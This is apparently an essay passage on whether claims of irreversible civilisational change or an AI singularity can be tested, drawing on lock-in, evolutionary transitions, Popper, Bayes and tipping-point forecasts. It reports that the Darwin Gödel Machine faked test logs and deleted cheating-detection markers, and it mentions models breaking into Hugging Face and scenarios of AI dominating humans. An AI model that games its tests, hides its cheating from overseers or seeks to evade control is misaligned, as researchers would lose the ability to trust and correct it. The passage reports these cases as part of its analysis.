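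Hysteresis can also keep a system in its new state. In the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, x leaves the upper state only when r drops below about −0.385. If r can't be negative, like the number of hours a day that people spend using a machine, then even reducing r to zero leaves x in the upper state. The evidence for this would be that the system stays in the new state even after the cause has returned to its old value.

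Reversing a change is often possible but expensive. When the United States refurbished its W76 nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it needed a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, after a delay of at least a year and about $69 million in extra costs. Anyone who says that reversing a change would cost too much should estimate the cost and say who would pay, since a government may easily afford a sum that would ruin a small firm.

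Finally, the people who could reverse a change may not want to. Marcus said of AI that people can switch it off but mostly choose not to. The evidence for this kind of change is that somebody has the authority and the money to reverse it but declines to. Such a change can last for centuries, but an election or a disaster could end it within a year.

These situations look alike because the old state fails to come back in all of them. A claim of irreversibility therefore has to specify what people want to restore, who would restore it, and over what period. Bordeaux closed its trams in 1958 and opened a new network in 2003, which restored a tram service but not the old lines. The loss was permanent for a passenger who waited ten years, but public authorities with decades and a large budget could reverse it. If a claim leaves all three details open, it can't be shown to be wrong, because its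 defender can always demand a fuller or faster restoration.

### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

Economists speak of lock-in when a technology persists because so many people already use it, even though a better one may exist. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to an early typewriter whose metal arms tended to jam. He argued that the layout outlasted this problem because typists and machines had to match, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and people could not easily unlearn their training. He cited wartime experiments by the US Navy, which suggested that retraining typists on a rival layout August Dvorak had patented in 1936 would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

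W. Brian Arthur showed how such a result can arise by chance in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also values a technology more if earlier buyers chose it. Take some illustrative numbers, with n_A and n_B as the numbers of earlier buyers:

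- a buyer who prefers A gets 10 + n_A from A, and n_B from B
- a buyer who prefers B gets n_A from A, and 10 + n_B from B

At first, people buy whichever technology they prefer, A or B. Once A leads by more than 10 purchases, even people who prefer B buy A, so the lead can only grow. If buyers arrive in random order, one technology takes over after 121 purchases on average, and each has an equal chance of winning.

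Arthur's buyers choose once and never reconsider, so his model doesn't allow them to switch back. If we let them switch, the obstacle is coordination. Suppose 1,000 people use A. Someone who prefers B and switches alone loses about 990. If all 1,000 switch together, those who prefer B each gain 10 and the others each lose 10. Sweden's drivers switched together on 3 September 1967, when they moved from the left side of the road to the right. In a referendum twelve years earlier, about 83% of voters had wanted to stay on the left.

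Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy experiments had poor controls, and that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time. They preferred a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists took about 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. With further practice, they improved less than a group that had kept QWERTY. Other studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why employers would ignore an investment that paid for itself in ten days. A partial answer, from David's account, is that employers hired typists who had already trained elsewhere. That answer is less convincing the larger the supposed gain.

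Whether retraining is worth the time depends on how much a person types. By a rough calculation, if retraining takes 100 hours and makes a person 5% faster, someone who types four hours a day recovers the time after about 525 working days, or two years. Someone who types half an hour a day needs about 17 years. The first person might reasonably switch and the second might not, but both could, since most computers now offer Dvorak's layout in their settings. QWERTY could therefore have survived for 150 years because switching is hard or because people have little interest in it, and its survival alone does not show which.

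### The biological standard

Biologists have found changes that are much harder to undo. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry noted that after many of the largest changes in the history of life, units that could once reproduce alone could reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe formed the complex cell, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Some insects formed colonies in which most members have no offspring.

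Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also explained why the parts rarely go back to living independently. A unit that has long lived inside a larger one may lose abilities it no longer uses, for reasons unrelated to why it joined. They called this contingent irreversibility.

The bacterium *Buchnera* is a clear example. It has lived inside the cells of aphids for well over 100 million years and makes nutrients missing from the plant sap they drink. Shuji Shigenobu and colleagues published the genome of one strain in 2000 and counted about 580 protein-coding genes, compared with more than 4,000 in its free-living relative *Escherichia coli*. An aphid's cells provide steady food and shelter, so losing a gene for surviving outside does *Buchnera* little harm. Each mother passes only a few bacteria to her young, which lets even harmful mutations spread by chance. *Buchnera* also rarely meets other bacteria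 from which it could pick up the missing genes.

Two partners can depend on each other and still have very different chances of leaving. *Buchnera* can no longer live alone, which makes its dependence irreversible in the strongest sense, at least without genetic engineering to restore the genes it has lost. Most aphids deprived of *Buchnera* grow poorly and have few or no young, but one group has lost the bacterium and now relies on a yeast-like fungus instead.

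To show that joining a larger whole is permanent, a biologist needs to establish that the parts have lost an ability they would need on their own. Joining is not enough, since several lineages of sweat bees have gone from living in colonies back to living alone. Their workers had kept the ability to mate and start a nest. No ant species is known to have returned to solitary life.

### Could humans and AI become one individual?

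Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg applied this theory to people and AI in a 2025 opinion article. Bownds (2025) reprints its opening in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. They imagine an AI system that does not replicate but spreads through the world's institutions, learning from people and shaping what they do. Competition and economic pressure would favour systems that fit into human life and coordinate it well. As people and AI came to depend on each other, natural selection could begin to act on the combination instead of on people alone.

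*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that researchers think the first signs of humans and AI combining are already visible. AI influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and who has access to education. People train AI, which then changes their behaviour, and those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to manage without it. If the two fully combined, people would supply reproduction and energy, while AI would be the centre for information. Hochberg does not consider this necessarily threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts also lost some autonomy and formed more stable kinds of life.

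In a later article, Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out what would have to be true. Human–AI combinations would have to differ from one another, produce new combinations, and pass their differences on. He considers three routes:

- **An AI that persists without reproducing.** It changes which people do well, but the combination has no offspring.
- **AI systems that reproduce and evolve by themselves.** They could become partners of humans, much as the ancestor of *Buchnera* became a partner of aphids.
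- **AI that children inherit.** Each child receives a system derived from those of its parents, so the combination has a line of descent.

The last route doesn't require any change to human genes. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argued that copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough. In 2026 he extended the argument to companies. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system, recruit new staff, and start a firm that resembled its parent. Selection could then work much faster, because a new firm doesn't take a human generation to develop.

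Rainey is less reassuring than Hochberg about who would be in charge. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome. He warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI.

The main difficulty with the 2025 proposal is that the AI system it describes does not replicate, and Rainey himself now places such systems "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality" unless the combination itself reproduces. The early signs show influence and reliance but no inheritance. By Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's standard, people would have to become unable to have and raise children without AI, which has not happened. ChatGPT has existed for less than a fifth of a human generation, which is too short to observe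 even one round of the inheritance that Rainey's third route requires.

The second route depends on who controls the copying. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry, in a paper summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that the distinction is useful but compares breeding AI to domestication, since people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. If so, today's AI systems resemble maize, which can no longer scatter its own seeds and depends on farmers who could grow something else.

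Szathmáry fears that this control will fail. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warned of a new major transition in which evolving AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would be irreversible for humans, but it would be an extinction, not a merger of parts into a larger whole. It could still count as a major transition under the 1995 theory, which also covers new ways of passing on information, such as human language.

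Recognising such a change is also a problem. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection that includes Rainey's paper, asks how anyone could assess guesses about a higher-level organism that may not exist or may only be beginning to emerge. Rainey's conditions help, because one can look for inheritance without knowing what the finished organism would be like. But they would not settle whether human and machine *thinking* had merged. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to be a single mind.

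By contrast, *Instrumental succession* calls the merger of humans and AI "a present reality", on the grounds that language models consist of human thought in another material. This is a claim about where AI came from. A library also consists of human thought, but that doesn't make readers and books one organism or prevent readers from leaving.

### Proposals for a reversibility threshold

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions. In the paper's scenario, governments hand more and more decisions to AGI because human deliberation is slow and expensive. Officials then lose the expertise they would need to challenge the machines, which makes further delegation look sensible. Beyond the threshold, normal institutional processes can't rebuild the lost capacity because rebuilding would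 be too expensive to compete with the machines.

His model tracks human decision-making capacity C from one year to the next:

C(t + 1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

Here D is the share of decisions that people hand over without deliberating, δ is the rate of loss from delegation, and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only in years when people do not use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With complete delegation and no practice, people keep 83% of their capacity from one year to the next.

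The equation has no term for regrowth. If people took back every decision and practised constantly, C would stop falling, but it could never rise. So the model assumes the irreversibility it is supposed to demonstrate. If we added a term that restored a twentieth of the lost capacity each year, half of it would return within about 14 years of delegation stopping. *The enrichment paradox (2026)* presents another model of dependence on AI, which includes recovery and predicts that it would be far slower than the original loss.

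Sahoo reports that institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case, and after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. But he gives no value for the threshold, and the date depends on what level of capacity counts as the point of no return. If institutions keep 83% of their capacity each year, it falls below half of its original level in about 4 years, below 5% in about 16, and below 1% in about 25. Sahoo leaves the threshold's location as an open question. He adds that it moves with the growth of AI and the depth of delegation, but gives no formula.

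He supports the model with figures for US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, which he says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. He also says these sums were about 86% and 52% of all federal spending. That can't be right, because the government spent more than $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is about 5% of that. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they show only that Congress did not restore the money, not that it couldn't or that anybody had lost the skills the money once paid for.

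Sahoo's proposed indicators, which include how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long policy experts stay in their jobs, are more useful. Researchers could measure both today, but a fall in either would be evidence only of decline. To test for a threshold, an agency would have to take a task back from AI and record how long it took to return to its old standard and how much that cost. If several agencies did this after delegating tasks for different lengths of time, a sharp rise in cost beyond a certain level of decline would support Sahoo's idea.

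In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define irreversible civilisational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human future, even if some people are still alive. Recovery would not have to bring back today's institutions. They give no universal numerical threshold, and ask anyone who assesses a collapse to name the functions that matter, measure how much of each has been lost, and say how much restoration would be sufficient.

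They also separate a forecast from a fact. An analyst who gives civilisation a 10% chance of recovering from some disaster is expressing uncertainty about what would happen, which does not make the collapse irreversible. A long wait does not prove permanence either. Suppose a damaged society has a 1% chance of recovering each year. It will almost certainly recover in the end, but there is a 37% chance that it will not have recovered after a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). An observer at that point could not distinguish it from a society that will never recover.

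For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting only that recovery had not happened by a stated date. Someone who claims that the change cannot be undone has to explain why no realistic way of undoing it remains. For an electricity grid run by AI, this would mean finding out how many engineers could still restart it by hand, how long it would take to train others, and whether anyone still makes the equipment they would need.

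## Can such a claim be tested, before or after the event?

To test whether a change is irreversible, somebody has to try to undo it and record what happens. Many claims about a singularity can't be tested this way because they concern an event with no date, or one that has supposedly already happened without visible signs.

### Predictions and prophecies

The philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career separating claims that evidence can count against from claims that only seem to rest on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally by combining conditional laws with the known positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, because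 the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper thought that success in predicting eclipses gives us no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

Nobody can refute the prophecy that machines will some day overtake us and change human life for good, because its defender can always answer that the day has not come yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns, since failing to see one here does not show that there are none elsewhere. Adding a deadline, such as 1 January 2030, makes the claim refutable. Popper did not think untestable ideas were meaningless or unimportant, and he expected some of them to become testable later.

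Good's intelligence explosion can be stated as a prediction that if AI systems do nearly all the work of designing their successors, each successor will arrive sooner than the one before. This would prove false if, for example, machines did all the design work but each generation still took a year because building the computers and running the experiments took that long.

Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, because anyone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it. Vinge thought that crossing the threshold would make the future unpredictable, but by Popper's argument it was already unpredictable in 1800. To show that a threshold made the difference, someone would have to find forecasts that used to work and no longer do.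 Popper's argument concerns what scientists will discover, but it doesn't rule out predicting how much. A publisher, for example, can estimate next year's number of chemistry papers without knowing what they will contain.

### Definitions that loosen

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) accused astrologers of a "soothsayer's trick", making their prophecies too vague to refute. He thought Marxists had eventually done something similar. Their early predictions of revolution were definite and failed, and later followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

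Popper had also seen how easy it is to find confirmations for a flexible theory. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who at once explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Any other case would have fitted Adler's theory just as well.

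The definition of the singularity has loosened too. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break in which machines overtake humanity, with Altman's, in which people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. People can look for Kurzweil's break and fail to find it. Altman's version is harder to test because each new AI capability may count as a sign that the change has arrived, but those capabilities would also appear if AI were simply getting better.

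Changing a theory after a failed prediction is sometimes legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, knowing they might find nothing there, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Someone who now expects a gentler singularity than before should take a similar risk by predicting an event that ordinary progress would not bring about and giving a date by which it will happen.

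Loose definitions also allow weak evidence to count. In 2025, Fortune concluded that Altman "may indeed be right" about the event horizon after describing the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The program had faked the logs of its tests, and when researchers tried to stop this, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the cheating. They caught it easily because they had a full record of its code changes, which it could not alter. The experiment is some evidence of self-improvement but not of a point of no return, because people could inspect everything the program had done to itself.

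### A point of no return that nobody can see

The hardest claim to test is that we have already passed the point of no return and cannot tell from inside. Bostrom's comparison with a black hole, quoted in The Week, illustrates this claim. Someone who falls in will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off for ever from the rest of the universe, although "everything still seems the same as before".

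Other writers use the event horizon to make a point about prediction. *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012) describes the view that nobody can see past the arrival of superintelligence, just as nobody outside a black hole can see in. The argument is that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence's actions would also be superintelligent. That doesn't make everything about a superintelligence unpredictable. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can safely predict losing to it. This objection doesn't affect Bostrom's comparison, which is about whether anyone can go back.

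People can lose control before anything looks different. If an oil tanker needs three kilometres to stop and there is a reef two kilometres ahead, the collision is already certain, but the passengers notice nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the chance to change course might disappear before economic growth speeds up, so waiting for faster growth could mean waiting too long.

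The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ shows a similar delay. If r stays just 0.001 above its threshold of about 0.385, x spends more than 70 units of time moving slowly past its old resting point before it jumps. Somebody who watched only x would see almost no change for most of that time. Crossing the threshold can still be reversed during the delay, because x returns to its old state if r is brought back to 0 while x is still negative.

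Bostrom's comparison also has a gap, because physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is, but nobody has a theory of civilisations that locates a threshold in this way. If a black hole does not spin, the radius of its horizon depends only on its mass. The radius is about 3 kilometres for each solar mass, so a hole of 4 million solar masses has its horizon about 12 million kilometres from the centre. Astronomers can weigh such a hole by watching the stars that orbit it. A traveller who felt nothing could therefore still calculate when she had crossed, using a theory that physicists had tested elsewhere.

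Indirect evidence can support a claim about a hidden threshold. The best would be a tested explanation of why the change can't be reversed, just as sea trials establish a tanker's stopping distance long before it nears a reef. Failed attempts to reverse the change would also count, provided the people who tried had the authority, the money and a serious plan. OpenAI shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence against a general loss of control, though it doesn't guarantee that the next shutdown attempt will work.

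A forecast that rival accounts do not make would also help. Suppose one person says organisations can no longer recover from giving up AI, and another says they are just used to having it. The two could agree to study organisations that give it up and check after a year which have regained their old performance. If a claim has none of this support, and its defenders can't say what else would differ if it were false, no observation can count for or against it.

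### How much should evidence change a belief?

One observation rarely refutes a claim about a whole society, so it is useful to ask how far each observation should move a belief. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Let T be the claim that a threshold has been crossed, F the claim that there has only been fast growth, and E some new evidence:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | F) × P(F)]

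Suppose someone gives T a probability of 10% and F 90%. An AI system then proves a famous theorem, which this person thinks was 90% likely given a threshold and 80% likely given fast growth alone. The probability of T rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. The proof may be a great achievement and fit the threshold claim very well, but it is weak evidence for a threshold because it was almost as likely without one.

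If no proof had arrived, the probability of a threshold would have fallen from 10% to about 5%. Evidence that is 50% likely given a threshold and only 5% likely without one would raise it from 10% to 53%. Given a threshold, this evidence is less likely than the proof was, but it raises the probability more because it is so unlikely without one.

Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations, each as weak as the proof, would raise the probability from 10% to about 27%. But ten news stories about AI in one year are not independent if they all report what the same new models can do. If crossing a threshold leaves everything looking the same, each ordinary observation is equally likely whether or not it has been crossed, so the probability stays at 10% after any number of them.

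The percentages in such a calculation are judgements, and two honest people may choose different ones. They must choose them before they see the evidence, which prevents some of the reinterpretation that Popper complained about. Popper would still have rejected the calculation because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think evidence could ever show that a theory was likely to be true. But he too wanted risky predictions, meaning outcomes that people would not expect unless they already believed the theory.

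### A bet and a forecasting question

Operationalising a claim means restating it as a measurable quantity, a value and a date. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversations.

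Under the terms Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on, three judges each interview the machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. The conversations lasted five minutes, so the result does not settle the bet. The bet's terms also make the test harder than it looks. Even a machine that the judges could not tell from the people would finish in the top half of the ranking only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour.

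The forecasting website Metaculus asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. Its terms require one system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it
- direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam, and 90% on average
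- solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, on the first attempt

A system that surpassed every professor but could not assemble the car would not count. This is somewhat arbitrary, but an arbitrary criterion that everyone accepted beforehand is more useful than a sensible one chosen afterwards.

Under both sets of terms, the answer can be a clear no. A yes to either question would show that a certain machine exists. That would not establish a singularity, because it would not show that civilisation had entered a new state or that people could not go back.

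### A theory that lists its own refutations

Zhao (2026) tries to make the merger of human and machine thinking testable in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*. The theory is that an AI system that works closely with someone for long enough stops being a model of that person's thinking and becomes part of it. This requires three things. The person and the system must adapt to each other over at least six months. The system must perform the mental task as well as the person does, including on new cases. Changing the system must also change what that particular person then thinks or decides.

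The theory depends on functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by the job it does and not by what it is made of. It also assumes that no part of thinking is both necessary for a task and invisible in behaviour. Zhao measures progress with a ratio:

E = (weighted total of the AI's scores on a set of mental tasks) / (weighted total of the person's own scores at the start)

Below 0.2, the system is a tool. From 0.2 to 0.5, it begins to count as part of the person's thinking, and above 0.5 it can stand in for the person on some tasks. Zhao does not derive these two boundaries.

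The paper's predictions have better-defined thresholds. In one example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy, and their accuracy varies by 8% from person to person. The AI then has to reach 92% of 75%, or 69%. Oddly, the standard gets easier as people's accuracy varies more. If it varied by 20%, the AI would need only 60%.

Zhao also lists five findings that would refute the theory, and they differ greatly in how likely they are to occur:

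- **Accuracy in predicting users stops improving for more than two years, despite at least ten times as much data.** This could happen, and researchers could agree that it had. But the rule needs a minimum level, because a system that stopped improving at 95% would count against the theory while doing what the theory predicts.
- **People show no measurable adaptation to the AI.** This is very unlikely. Zhao grants that people adapt even to spell-checkers, and a large enough study can detect a tiny change.
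- **People can still tell AI writing from human writing, however long the training lasts.** No date would ever establish this, since someone could always train the system for longer. It would become testable if Zhao named a year by which judges must do no better than chance.
- **Changes in models and changes in users show no correlation.** A big news story could shift both at once, so some correlation is almost certain. Zhao describes a better test elsewhere in the paper, which is to alter the AI at random and see how its user's decisions change.
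- **A system reproduces everything a person does but lacks the mental function behind it.** If the lack showed up in behaviour, the system would not have reproduced everything. Zhao suggests trying it on related tasks that the person finds easy. It could fail these, but a defender might reply that it had never met the requirement to handle new cases.

So only the first condition could clearly count against the theory, and it needs revision. Zhao's test for deskilling is stronger than most of the list. The test is whether the person and the AI together handle new problems at least as well as the person alone did at the start. If they do worse, the person has lost an ability that the AI has not replaced.

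None of the five conditions concerns irreversibility, so the theory could meet them all even if people could still go back. Zhao does recommend testing people regularly without their AI. If researchers also recorded how quickly lost abilities returned, they would learn something about whether the change was permanent.

### Warning signs before a threshold

Some systems give a warning before they tip, because they recover from small shocks more and more slowly. In the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, a small disturbance to the lower state halves in 0.35 units of time when r is 0. This takes 0.81 units at r = 0.3 and about 3.7 at r = 0.38. The restoring force vanishes at the threshold.

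Researchers can look for this slowing without disturbing the system, because random shocks already disturb it. When recovery is slow, the effects of shocks accumulate and the variance grows. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. In this example, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart is about 0.14 at r = 0 and 0.83 at r = 0.38. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) explains that this correlation should reach 1 at the tipping point, and describes attempts to "predict" ancient climate shifts from the records that preceded them.

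Such signals can give false alarms and can miss real tipping points. Larger shocks increase the variance even if the system is as stable as before, and some systems tip without losing stability first. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes tipping at a bifurcation from tipping caused by a random shock or by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. In the last two cases, the system can leave its old state while that state still exists.

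In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings identified a further problem with learning from past collapses. They simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and picked out the runs that had collapsed by chance. These runs showed the standard warning signals unusually often. To collapse by chance, a system has to drift a long way in one direction, and this drift looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studies only famous collapses will therefore find warnings that would not have predicted them. Boettiger and Hastings recommended repeated experiments, which also include the systems that did not collapse.

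Even a fairly good alarm is often wrong when real thresholds are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are approaching a threshold, and an alarm detects 80% of these but also goes off for 20% of the others. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, will be correct. Anyone who tried the method on societies would also need a long series of comparable shocks, such as repeated failures of the same AI service, and a record of how long people took to get back to normal after each.

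### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists have tried to calculate the year a system will tip. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used rising variance and autocorrelation to estimate that the AMOC, the Atlantic current system, would collapse around mid-century if emissions continued on their current course. beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gives their range as 2025 to 2095. ScienceAlert quotes their appeal not to ignore "such clear indicators of an imminent collapse".

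The forecast is conditional in Popper's sense because it depends on emissions, but it also depends on several other conditions. Scientists have monitored the current continuously only since 2004, according to the World Climate Research Programme, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used about 150 years of sea surface temperatures from one region of the North Atlantic as a substitute. They also assumed that the control parameter was moving steadily towards its critical value, as they explain in a conference abstract. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave the year as 2057 but wrote that the data only "marginally fulfilled" the conditions for an early warning.

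Estimates of the time left before a threshold depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a system's rate of recovery has fallen by half over 100 years. If the rate keeps falling in a straight line, it will reach zero in another 100 years. Near a bifurcation like the one in the equation above, however, the square of the rate falls in a straight line when the cause changes steadily. The square has dropped from 1 to 0.25, so only 33 years remain. If measurement error means the rate could be anywhere between 40% and 60% of its original value, this estimate ranges from 19 to 56 years.

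Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested the real forecast in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They objected to the assumptions behind the extrapolation, to using one region's temperature to represent the whole current, and to how researchers had filled gaps in the old records. When they varied the data and the region, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that nobody could reliably calculate a date from the historical record, even if the current is approaching a threshold.

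*Predicting tipping points* also questions what the date refers to, because the collapses in climate models may be jumps between two stable states or temporary responses that only look like jumps. The estimate also conflicts with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which considered a full collapse in this century unlikely. A later abstract, *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse*, responds to such criticism by combining several substitute measures and extracting the signal they share. That might reduce the measurement error, but it would not show that the control parameter will keep changing at the same rate.

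The critics do not deny the danger. Niklas Boers, who wrote the 2024 critique with Ben-Yami, also co-wrote the 2025 paper *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*. Researchers can have evidence that a threshold is getting closer without knowing when the system will reach it. Oceanographers at least agree on which current they are studying and have a physical theory of what drives it. Forecasting a year for the singularity, as Kurzweil does with 2045, is harder because there is no agreed quantity to measure and no tested theory of where the threshold lies.

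## What became of earlier thresholds that had a date?

Several people have named the year in which civilisation or its machines would cross a threshold, and some of those years have passed. The best-documented case concerns the number of people alive, which demographers know how to measure.

### Infinity on a Friday

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In November 1960 he and two of his students published a short paper in the journal *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026:

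N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Most population models assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space. The authors argued that people are different because they can talk to each other and form "coalitions" against hunger, disease and other dangers. A larger population makes a more effective coalition, so the growth rate per person rises with the population:

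dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The data gave k = 0.99, so growth was roughly proportional to the square of the population, which is enough to produce a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The paper prints this share as 0.445, apparently by mistake, since its formula gives 0.50. A doubling that began in 1960 would take about 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8.

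The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people:

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 contribution to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to his *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it began to fall behind around 1993. The two accounts understandably differ slightly, because the actual and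 predicted populations were nearly equal at about that time. Until then, the formula had done better than professional forecasters. The economist Javier Birchenall found that conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

Population growth stopped accelerating three years after the paper appeared, but this didn't show in the totals for another thirty years. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.6% in 1963. The real rate that year was about 2.3%, which is why the population ran ahead of the formula. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the real rate peaked that year. It then fell, while the formula's rate had to reach 2.7% by 1990 and 14% by 2020. Anyone who checked only the totals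 in 1985 would have thought they confirmed the formula.

### Why the feedback stopped

The paper treated the population growth rate as a rough measure of living standards, so it predicted that population would keep growing faster as people became better off. For a time it did, because better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. Then fertility fell as people got contraception and moved to cities, and as more women had schooling and paid work, so rising living standards no longer raised the growth rate.

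Von Foerster and his students had recommended something like this, a "peoplo-stat" that would control population the way a thermostat controls temperature. They calculated that the birth rate had to fall to about half its 1960 level, and it is now slightly below half. Their paper may not have contributed to the decline, since most couples who had fewer children had never heard of it.

It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the date. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), published within days of the paper, reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors replied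 that Coale might ask a physicist to explain the equations. MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that von Foerster himself had mistaken a parody for a hostile letter. He wrote a withering answer, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned of his mistake.

The exact day was surely chosen playfully. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and rounding leaves about five possible days, one of which was both a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday. The year was a real calculation, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin extends into 2032, but the forecast fails even with the latest date. With the other constants unchanged, that date implies more than 20 billion people in 2024, when there were 8.2 billion.

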